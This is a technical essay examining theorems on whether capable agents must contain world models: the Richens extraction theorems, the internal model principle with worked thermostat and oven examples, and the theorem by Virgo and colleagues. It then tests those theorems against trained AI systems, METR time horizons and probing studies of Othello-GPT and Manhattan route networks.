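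The theorem proves that an outsider with access to an agent's whole policy can compute the transition probabilities, so "encode" would be the safest verb. "Need" is accurate if it means that no agent can meet the theorem's conditions unless its policy determines those probabilities, but it also suggests that the agent relies on a model when it acts, which the theorem doesn't prove. "Contain" avoids that suggestion but creates another unproven one, that there is a model somewhere inside the agent.

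A lookup table can yield a correct extractable model without internally representing the door's probability. Suppose the robot answers questions about the door from a table with one row for each value of k. Rows 0 to 29 contain "wait", and rows 30 to 100 contain "push". The table meets the theorem's conditions for this transition, but the number 0.3 appears nowhere in it. The robot reads a single row for each goal, and only someone who compares the rows can work out how often the door opens.

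The information still has to come from the robot. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets their conditions, and that its only input is the agent's policy. So an outsider who recovers 0.3 for one door and 0.8 for another must have learned the difference from the robots. Richens and colleagues contrast this with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. With a probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe.

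They go too far when they conclude that a capable agent's internal activity must encode a world model because the policy is a function of that activity. When the robot receives the goal with k = 60, its internal activity only has to determine whether more than 60 openings are likely. The probability of 0.3 is inferred from the robot's choices across many separate goals, so its activity at any one moment doesn't have to encode that number. The fixed parts of the system that produce all these choices, such as the network's weights or the rows of the table, must contain the information, but it could be in a form that nothing in the system ever uses as a probability.

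Richens and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they leave open whether the agent uses the encoded model and make no deeper claim about what it knows. The 2024 paper makes the bolder claim that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", though it defines understanding as having learned a causal model.

Popular accounts tend to repeat the bold claim without its limitation. The online essay *No World Model, No General AI* reports that Google DeepMind researchers showed that general agents need a world model. This is close to the paper's conclusion, but readers who take "world model" to mean something the agent consults will think the paper proved much more than it did. Zhu remarks that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

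The fullest published criticism concerns the 2024 theorem, but it applies equally to that theorem's successor. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* praises the result as a real advance for selection theorems but calls the term "world model" in the theorem paper's title misleading. It argues that whether an agent has a world model depends on its structure, specifically on whether its thinking draws on a separate part that represents the world. The theorem is about behaviour, and shows only that someone can reconstruct the environment's causal diagram by questioning the agent.

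The commentary adds that the reconstructed diagram uses the *outsider's* variables. One outsider could ask a person or a language model about salt intake, blood pressure and inflamed arteries, and another could ask about diet, heart risk and life expectancy. They would recover different causal diagrams from the same mind, and neither would have to match the concepts that mind uses. The commentary therefore prefers the term "implicit behavioral causal world model". The author who replied in the comments welcomed the post and answered the point about unknown changes, but did not address this objection.

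The commentary also compares the theorem to the classic result that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximised a utility function. That result doesn't show that the agent calculates such a function. Richens and colleagues point out that results of this kind let an observer attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random, and those beliefs may be false. Their own procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, within a known error. An extractable model is therefore stronger evidence of learning than an attributed one, but it still doesn't show what happens inside the agent.

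The procedure can also miss an existing model. An agent might represent its environment accurately but plan too badly to meet the regret bound, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the procedure will recover the model. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might still find it. An extractable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an internal representation.

Some of the paper's conclusions require only that the agent's policy encode the environment's dynamics. If nobody can learn those dynamics from the available data, then no training method can produce an agent that meets the regret bound in that environment. This limit on capability applies to lookup tables as much as to planners. Model-free training does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. It can succeed without a separate model, but the resulting policy has to contain the same information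 that a model would.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that would recover the agent's own view of the world. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't prove that capable agents have one.

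## Using control theory's internal model principle and its observer-based successor

The extraction theorems leave open what happens inside an agent. An older result from control theory, the internal model principle, does concern a controller's internal structure. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) states that, for linear systems and under certain conditions, a controller that removes all error despite an outside disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

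Many writers treat the internal model principle as the rigorous form of the good regulator theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* describes the 1970 requirement as "formalized in linear control" by the principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* says only that the principle plays a similar role. But people who cite the two results together usually have in mind a model of the thing being regulated, or of the whole environment. The principle concerns only the source of the disturbance, or of a moving target that the controller has to follow, so the controller may contain nothing about the thing it regulates.

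### A room with the oven left on

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds its target temperature, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x + u + d.

The term −x is heat leaking out through the walls, u is the effect of an air conditioner (negative when it cools), and the disturbance d is heat from an oven left on, which is constant at 1. Without the air conditioner, the room settles one degree too warm.

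A proportional controller cools in proportion to the error. With a gain of 9, u = −9x, so dx/dt = −10x + 1 and the room settles at x = 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no finite gain would remove it, because the air conditioner cools only while the room is too warm.

The controller can also have a memory, m, that accumulates the error, so that dm/dt = 20x and u = −9x − m. While the room is too warm, m grows and the cooling increases. Boyd explains in the lecture notes *Integral action* that a constant error produces a constant reaction from a proportional controller, but a growing reaction from one with this kind of memory. The memory stops changing only when x is zero. By then m = 1 and u = −1, which exactly cancels the oven's heat. Engineers call this kind of memory an integrator, and industrial controllers use it widely.

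The integrator is the "model" in the internal model principle. A constant disturbance obeys the equation dd/dt = 0, and when there is no error the integrator obeys the same equation, dm/dt = 0. It models the class of disturbance, not the room. Changing the room therefore makes no difference to the final error, but changing the kind of disturbance does:

| Situation | Final error, proportional control | Final error with an integrator |
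|---|---|---|
| Constant disturbance of 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Same, but the walls leak twice as fast | 0.09 | 0 |
| Same, but the air conditioner is half as strong | 0.18 | 0 |
| Disturbance rises by 1 per unit of time | Grows without limit | 0.05 |
| Disturbance is sin t | Swings up to 0.10 either way | Swings up to 0.05 either way |

A second integrator would remove the error in the fourth row, and an oscillator with the right period would remove it in the fifth. Each addition copies the equation that generates the disturbance.

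With the weaker air conditioner, m settles at 2 instead of 1, because cancelling the same oven's heat now takes a command twice as large. So m stores the required command, which equals the disturbance only when the air conditioner has its original strength. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the internal model in nonlinear systems the same way, as a model of the input that keeps the error at zero.

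The proof is short for constant disturbances. With a proportional gain of k, the room's error is 1/(1 + k), which is zero only if the gain is infinite. An integrator has infinite gain for constant signals, because a constant input makes its output grow forever. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* extends this kind of calculation to other reference signals. It finds that the controller must contain the reference signal as a mathematical factor, but need not contain anything else. The post expresses doubt that this is interesting, because the result shows only that one notion of containing a model is equivalent to another.

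The internal model principle is useful to engineers because they can use it to work out what to add to a controller. Bin and colleagues note that biologists use it in reverse, to work out from an organism's behavior what mechanism to look for. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, can find food only because it adapts to sudden changes in the concentration of an attractant. A biologist who sees it adapt perfectly to a step change has a reason to look for a chemical integrator.

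The integrator doesn't always have to be in the controller. Boyd points out that some systems integrate by themselves, such as a mass that moves when pushed. If the mass slides freely, a controller without an integrator can bring it to rest exactly on a fixed target. But if someone attaches a weak spring to the mass, holding it on target takes a constant force, and the error returns. This is why the 1976 principle requires the error to stay at zero even when the regulated system's properties change.

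### What the principle assumes

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that needs only sets and functions, so it isn't limited to linear systems. It divides the world into a controller, a plant (here, the room) and an exosystem, which generates the disturbance or target. The theorem has four conditions:

- *Internal stability.* Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches a regime in which the exosystem's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.
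- *Perfect regulation.* In that regime, the error is exactly zero.
- *Error feedback.* Outside events affect the controller only when there is an error. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- *Detectability.* Different states of the exosystem lead, sooner or later, to different states of the controller.

Each state of the exosystem therefore has its own matching state in the controller, and the two systems change state in step. This is because the controller must keep cancelling the disturbance even when the error is zero and it receives no information from outside. If the disturbance oscillates, for example, the controller must generate an oscillating signal by itself. Wonham compares this to the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to "steer by the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes.

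Wonham also sketches a second version, which doesn't assume error feedback. If regulation remains perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the exosystem and the plant, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

This conclusion is much stronger than the 1970 theorem's. In the room example, the integrator even qualifies as an internal representation, because its value corresponds to the disturbance, the controller uses that value, and changing it would change the cooling.

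However, the theorem's conditions already contain most of its conclusion. In the comments under Harwood's explainer *The Internal Model Principle*, a reader complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting claim is that the conditions hold naturally for real controllers that work.

Many controllers violate the error feedback condition. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that these controllers tolerate a small margin of error and have to keep reacting to noise to stay within it, so they never stop taking input. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify another assumption in this line of work, that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of everything else. Without that assumption, they can show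 only that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself, not that it models the environment in particular.

The original linear version is better established but applies to fewer systems. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, nonlinear systems have no complete counterpart with the same guarantees unless they meet several extra structural conditions.

### Clocks, a rock and a bicycle

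Harwood (2025), in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, asked whether Wonham's abstract version could serve as a selection theorem, and concluded that it would need a lot of work. Harwood lists seven shortcomings, some of which limit the systems the theorem covers. It excludes any agent that stays on course by constantly correcting itself. It also excludes randomness, since a controller that takes no input can't keep up with an unpredictable environment. The model covers only the good states, although an agent that has to steer the world out of bad states presumably needs to model those too. The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent steers from worse states to better ones.

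The other three shortcomings concern what counts as a model. Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their hands always match, so by the principle's standard each clock models the other. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running. The clocks are only correlated, with no causal link to update the model when the world changes. The example also shows that the "controller" need not act on anything, and that the principle's conditions are very easy to meet.

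*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a more elaborate example. A slightly radioactive rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity decays predictably, so the rock also works as a clock. Anyone who knows the rock's position and the time elapsed can work out the height of the present wave. If its states are grouped suitably, the rock therefore meets the principle's criteria for a model of the waves.

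The paper objects that the rock doesn't use this "model" for anything. One also has to know the waves already to group the rock's states correctly. A bicycle's suspension also meets the criteria on ground that gradually levels out, because the length of the spring matches the height of the ground. But the spring can't predict the next bump.

These examples are a serious problem for inferring a world model from the abstract version. They are less of a problem for the linear theorem of 1976, because the rock controls nothing, while the theorem's controller has to use feedback to drive a real error to zero even when the plant changes. Harwood likewise accepts that the linear version describes useful regulators.

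### Regulators with no evident model

A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It has no integrator and lets the temperature drift up and down within a band. Because its regulation isn't perfect, the internal model principle doesn't apply. The 1970 theorem doesn't apply either, because its setup has no feedback.

Bishop and Nasuto nevertheless hold that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature "in the relevant sense", and fully accept that regulation requires internal models. Their claim about the thermostat is true only if the relevant sense is very weak. Many thermostats have a dead zone, a range of temperatures in which the switch stays as it was. The heating may be either on or off at a temperature in that range, so the switch's state isn't a function of the temperature. It carries some information about the temperature,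 but does not meet the 1970 definition of a model.

The field of artificial life has more striking examples. Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, imagined small vehicles with light sensors wired straight to their wheels. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp, although nothing in it stores the lamp's position. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce agents with small neural networks, one of which moves left and right beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Beer explained this behaviour by analysing the agent and the object as one dynamical system, without relying on a picture of either shape inside the agent.

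One response to such cases is to give up on a general theorem. Virgo and colleagues instead change the definition of a model.

### The good set and the regulating set

Their theorem describes the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that move in discrete steps:

1. The agent's state, x, determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state, y, determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading.
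3. The reading and x determine the agent's next state.

Nothing is random, and the sensor may reveal only part of the environment's state.

An observer then chooses the good set, which contains every pair (x, y) that counts as success. Because the set contains pairs, the goal can concern the environment, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, or the agent itself, as when an animal maintains its body temperature.

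A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the coupled machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. This is a lenient standard, because it requires only one starting point from which the machines always stay in the good set.

The belief map comes directly from the regulating set. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

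ψ(x) = {y : the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set}.

These beliefs have no probabilities. They only separate what is possible from what is not.

To count as beliefs, they also have to change sensibly. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of several states, takes an action and sees a reading. They can work out where each state would have led and rule out any that would have given a different reading. The belief map is *consistent* if the agent's next belief always includes every remaining possibility. The belief may also include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

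### Beliefs for a thermostat with two states

Suppose a thermostat is either on or off. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "hot" at 21°C or above, and "neither" at 20°C. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a hot reading turns it off, and "neither" leaves it as it was. The good set consists of all pairs in which the room is between 19°C and 21°C.

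If the thermostat starts on at 19°C, the system goes through four pairs and then repeats:

| Thermostat | Room now | Room next | Reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19°C | 20°C | Neither | On |
| On | 20°C | 21°C | Hot | Off |
| Off | 21°C | 20°C | Neither | Off |
| Off | 20°C | 19°C | Cold | On |

The four pairs on the left form a regulating set. Grouping them by the thermostat's state gives the belief map:

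- ψ(on) = {19°C, 20°C}
- ψ(off) = {20°C, 21°C}

To check that the map is consistent, we can start with the thermostat on, which represents the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C. The thermostat heats the room, so the next temperature must be 20°C or 21°C. If the reading is "hot", only 21°C remains possible. The thermostat then turns off, which represents the belief that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. This belief includes the right temperature but is less precise than it could be, because the thermostat has only two states and can't record that the room is at exactly 21°C. The other cases work in the same way.

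The belief depends on the observer's choices as well as on the thermostat. If the observer also accepts 18°C and 22°C, the largest regulating set has eight pairs. With the same wiring, the "on" state now corresponds to a vaguer belief, that the room is somewhere from 18°C to 21°C, and the "off" state to a similarly vaguer one, that it is somewhere from 19°C to 22°C. The observer could also keep the original four pairs, which still form a regulating set.

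### What the theorem proves

Virgo and colleagues also define the agent's goal. When the agent is in state x, its goal is satisfied if the environment is in a state that forms a good pair with x. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it, using the true environment as its model, as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

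The proof matches the two definitions part by part:

- The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the belief map is consistent. Both statements mean that, from any pair in the set, the environment's next state is one that the agent's next belief allows.
- The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when everything the agent believes possible also satisfies its goal.
- The regulating set is non-empty exactly when the agent has a possible belief in at least one state.

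The belief map therefore contains the same information as the regulating set, in a different notation. As a result, the agent's beliefs are never false while the system stays in the regulating set, because the environment's actual state is always among those the agent believes possible.

An observer can ascribe beliefs about an environment to an agent that isn't in it, because the theorem requires only that the agent would regulate that environment if someone put it there. For example, an observer can ascribe beliefs about a living room to a thermostat in its box on a shop shelf.

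### The doorstop, and advice for designers

A doorstop has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. It holds the door open just by being there, so it is a good regulator and the theorem applies to it. With only one state, it has only one belief, which is the whole regulating set. This is the belief that the door, the draughts and the people passing through are in some condition from which the door stays open. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the doorstop can consistently keep the same belief forever.

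The model in this interpretation may be very complicated, since it can include the hinges and the weather, but the doorstop contains none of that detail. Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial because the belief never depends on the doorstop's state, and they say it need not be taken seriously. Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents fall somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. For example, a vehicle that reacts only to its latest reading would have beliefs that change with the light but don't depend on earlier readings.

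Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to build a model first, and the belief map also shows what is wrong with it. The thermostat's belief map came from the regulating set, which came from running the thermostat, so the model was available only after the regulator worked. Similarly, someone can cut a wedge of wood to make a doorstop without first working out its belief map. A detective's knowledge of the case is part of doing the job, but a designer can't use the theorem to distinguish regulators that need such knowledge from those that don't.

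### The link to the internal model principle

The same four researchers, Baltieri and colleagues, had already connected the internal model principle to this kind of interpretation. In their version of the principle, a model is a simplified system that changes in step with the system it models. They prove that any such model can also be interpreted as having beliefs that it updates consistently, so a controller that *is* a model in the control-theory sense also *has* one.

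These beliefs are very limited. The controller takes no input while regulation is perfect, so its beliefs change over time but don't depend on observations. They also never overlap, because each state of the modelled system belongs to exactly one state of the controller. The two-state thermostat doesn't fit this pattern, because its beliefs overlap at 20°C and it needs its sensor reading to determine when to switch.

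The internal model principle also requires the controller to observe the plant's whole state. That is reasonable for some factory machines, but not for an animal or a robot whose camera shows only part of a room. The later theorem drops this requirement and the principle's other assumptions. Both results concern deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend theirs to random ones.

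### Whether the trade is worth it

The later theorem can cover every regulator in its setting, including the apparent counterexamples, because even a belief that never changes counts as a model. It also depends heavily on the observer, who decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. The resulting model is therefore one that the observer attributes to the agent. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

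This trade-off makes sense for Artificial Life, because researchers can then describe a doorstop, a vehicle and a detective in the same terms and ask how they differ. It is a poor one for inferring what an AI system contains from its success, because the premise that the system regulates well already provides the regulating set, and the theorem only rewrites that set as beliefs. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the system contains anything that makes predictions, or that an engineer could find it.

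A measure of how far a model is from trivial is still missing. Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring interpretations numerically but don't propose a score. Mutual information is one candidate. Over the thermostat's four-step cycle, the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and knowing whether the thermostat is on or off reduces this to 1 bit, so the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the room. The doorstop's state carries none about the door. But a theorem that guaranteed a minimum score would have to exclude doorstops, so it would need assumptions about the task. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem makes such assumptions when it subtracts what a blind policy could achieve.

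## Checking whether a trained AI system meets the conditions

The theorems differ in how well the system must perform, on how many tasks, with how little memory, and in what it gets to see:

| Theorem | Performance | Range of tasks | Memory | What the system observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem (1970) | Lowest possible entropy, no needless randomness | One | No condition | The full state |
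| Wentworth's repaired theorem | Optimal | Any two posteriors must call for different actions in some task | As small as optimal decisions allow | Possibly only part of the state, and before it learns the task |
| Touchette-Lloyd theorem | Any, but only improvement beyond the blind baseline counts | One | No condition | Anything |
| Extraction theorem for changed environments (2024) | Regret bound after every change | Many changes to one environment | No condition | A description of each change |
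| Extraction theorem for many goals (2025) | Failure rate below 100% on every goal | All goals up to some depth above 1 | No condition | The full state |
| Internal model principle | Zero error, even if the plant changes | One | No condition | Nothing new while the error is zero |
| Theorem by Virgo and colleagues | Success from at least one starting point | One | No condition | Anything |

Two systems can serve as test cases. One is a language model that fixes software by reading a bug report, editing files and running tests. The other is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no component for predicting the next board.

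| Theorem | Language model fixing software | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | Fails: not optimal, sees only part of the state | Fails: sees the whole board, but does not always play optimally |
| Repaired theorem | Tasks may be varied enough, but optimality and minimal memory fail | Fails: one task, and the board never disappears |
| Touchette-Lloyd | Applies, but nobody can calculate the baseline | Applies, but adds little, since the moves plainly depend on the board |
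| Extraction, changed environments | Unknown | Original version fails, because moves change the board |
| Extraction, many goals | Original version fails; unknown for the extended one | Fails: one goal, and some moves are irreversible |
| Internal model principle | Fails: errors remain and input keeps arriving | Fails: the agent keeps looking at the board |
| Virgo and colleagues | Holds if nothing is random and the observer picks a suitable good set | Holds on the same terms |

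The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Irreversible moves violate this assumption and are easy to overlook. In Sokoban, for example, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out again. A Rubik's cube meets the assumption because every turn can be undone. The theorem's error bound contains the factor P(1 − P), and in a puzzle without chance every transition probability P is 0 or 1, so the bound is zero. One could therefore recover the cube's exact rules from a machine that accepted arbitrary goals about the cube and met the regret bound.

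The language model doesn't meet two conditions of the original theorem, because it can't see every relevant file, server or user, and it normally chooses its words partly at random. Cifuentes extended the theorem to cover both cases, but the environment's transition probabilities must still stay the same over time, and a software update can change them suddenly.

### Why a transformer need not compress its past

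Wentworth's repaired theorem depends on a bottleneck, and most language models don't have the right kind. They are transformers, networks that turn each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. When the network processes the newest token, an operation called attention lets it use what it computed for every earlier token in its context, the text it can currently read.

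Suppose such a network receives 1,000 reports about the fair coin from an assistant who is right nine times out of ten. The difference between the numbers of "heads" and "tails" reports determines the posterior and has 1,001 possible values, so about 10 bits are enough to store it. But the transformer can keep all 1,000 reports and count them when someone asks for a prediction, so it doesn't have to replace them with the difference.

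A recurrent network, by contrast, carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next and has no other access to the past, so if it predicts the coin optimally, its state must determine the posterior. This still doesn't satisfy Wentworth's condition, because the state may hold much more than the posterior. For example, a 60-move game record with 60 possible squares per move takes at most about 354 bits, while a state made of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. A recurrent network of that size could keep the whole game record without summarizing it, though a long enough input would force it to discard something.

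Language models sometimes face a bottleneck on long jobs. When the transcript outgrows the context, many coding agents write a summary and continue from that. The summary looks like Wentworth's M, and anyone can read it. However, the agent can still reread the files on disk, so the summary doesn't have to contain everything relevant to later tasks. Ordinary training also doesn't select the shortest summary that permits optimal decisions.

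So the theorem gives no reason to expect a posterior inside a transformer, but experiments have found one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with a few hidden states. With three hidden states, each posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such process, the posteriors after all the possible sequences form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle reproduced this fractal, more sharply as training went on.

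In another process, some posteriors imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network's activity distinguished these too, although the information was spread over several layers. The network therefore represented more than predicting the next token requires, probably because training scores it at every position and attention lets later predictions reuse what it computed earlier.

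Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The standard calculation updates the posterior one token at a time, but attention handles the earlier tokens in parallel. They found that attention carries out a restricted form of the update that suits parallel processing. Both results concern small networks and processes that the researchers had written themselves, so they knew which posterior to look for. They would not know this for ordinary text, such as a bug report, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind it.

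### Why a benchmark score is not a regret bound

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can handle comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR. People attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success at a task from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

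These figures can't be put directly into the 2025 extraction theorem, which requires a goal depth and a failure rate δ. If every five minutes of human work counted as one subgoal, 27 hours would be a goal of depth 324, and a 50% success rate would look like a δ of 50%. For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, the theorem's bound on the error would then be √(0.42/(323 × 0.5)), or about 0.05. The model would seem to have learned its environment's transition probabilities to within about five percentage points.

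That calculation treats an average as a guarantee. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is close to 50%, but on the tasks it always failed, the measured δ is 100%, which makes the bound infinite.

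METR runs each task six times, and a model that fails all six runs may still have some chance of success on that task. A model with a 39% chance of success would fail all six about 5% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the results whether δ is below 100% on those tasks, or on tasks that weren't included.

The condition is harder to meet for a model that samples its words at random, because δ must be below 50% on every goal, and at the 50% horizon the *average* failure rate is already 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter. If that ratio still held, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to between five and six hours, and the 80% success rate would also be an average.

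A bigger benchmark could not cover every goal either. Two options at each of ten steps give 1,024 possible sequences, and a goal can allow any set of them, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible goals. The proof needs only a set of bets on each transition, but even the 20-state environment in which Richens and colleagues tested their procedure has up to 500 transitions. At about 100 bets per transition, an evaluator would have to check up to about 50,000 goals. By comparison, a METR evaluation consists of around 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one or two weeks.

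The time a task takes a human is also a poor substitute for depth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks barely got harder for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so difficulty rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons are also uncertain. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their doubling time.

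Good average performance does not guarantee success on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. An agent can therefore do well on day-long programming tasks and still fail completely at a related task that people can do.

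Average performance may still be enough in practice, as it was in the extraction experiment with planning agents, but no theorem yet guarantees that it is.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Since the theorems' conditions mostly fail or remain untested, the case for world models in trained networks rests on examining their internals. The classic experiment is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello, a board game where players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The network received each game as a list of the squares played, with the 60 playable squares as its vocabulary. The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

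After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on a set that included such games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in the trained network, so the network appeared to represent the board in a complicated form.

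The earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong feature, whether each disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe was then right on up to 99.6% of squares. Colour itself is of little use for predicting both players' moves, which is what the network does.

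If a probe predicts the board better than guessing on new games, the network's activity must vary with the board, which meets the *information* condition. The result should be compared with a control, because a probe can be right about 74% of the time even on an untrained network, whose random weights preserve some information about the moves. A linear probe is better evidence than a powerful one, which could work out the board by itself. It also matters whether the input already contains the answer. A square is occupied if its name has come up in the game, so a probe that detects empty squares shows little about what the network has computed. Detecting who owns a disc shows more, because the owner depends on every flip since the disc was placed.

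Probes can also miss information that a network contains, as the failure with black and white shows. Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the network's activity in the middle of a computation until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that square changed. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. Changing the activity reduced the errors from about 2.7 per position to 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones.

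Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, and the predictions adjusted with 0.02 errors. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and removing that signal for a disc changes the predictions too. This is the closest Othello-GPT comes to a model of dynamics, but it describes a move that has already happened, and none of these results show that the network predicts what a move would do.

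An intervention shows that the network uses the information, because the researchers change only one part of its activity and any change in the output must have come through that part. But the result can mislead. The edit may put the network in a state that never arises naturally, where its reaction reveals little about how it normally works. The edited direction may also encode a second variable, so that the edit changes both. The impossible positions address the related worry that the network merely recognises familiar boards, but they don't address either of these problems.

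A negative result is just as hard to interpret. Othello-GPT's later layers partly corrected the altered square, so the best results required edits at five layers in a row. Someone who edited a single layer might have concluded that the network did not use the board. A network can also have a second way to compute the same output. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in those endgames, so it probably combines the board with shortcuts.

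Richens and colleagues object that the argument is circular if researchers assume that editing an agent's representations will change its behaviour consistently, because that more or less assumes a causal world model. The warning is fair, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues measured the change and could have found none.

The finding has held up beyond the original network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models had learned very similar features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one design, but all the models were trained on one game with exact rules.

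### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can have much of the right information and still lack a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity, so by the usual tests they seemed to have an accurate model of the city.

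The researchers then checked for coherence. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, just as two sequences of moves that reach the same tic-tac-toe position should allow the same next moves. The networks often treated such routes differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible places.

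This mattered once the researchers replaced about 1% of turns with detours. The share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths then fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random wandering had more coherent maps, and an Othello network trained on random games had a more coherent model of the game than one trained on championship games. Experts and taxi drivers stick to sensible moves, so their records leave out much of what is possible. This agrees with the extraction theorems, which depend mainly on a wide range of goals or changes.

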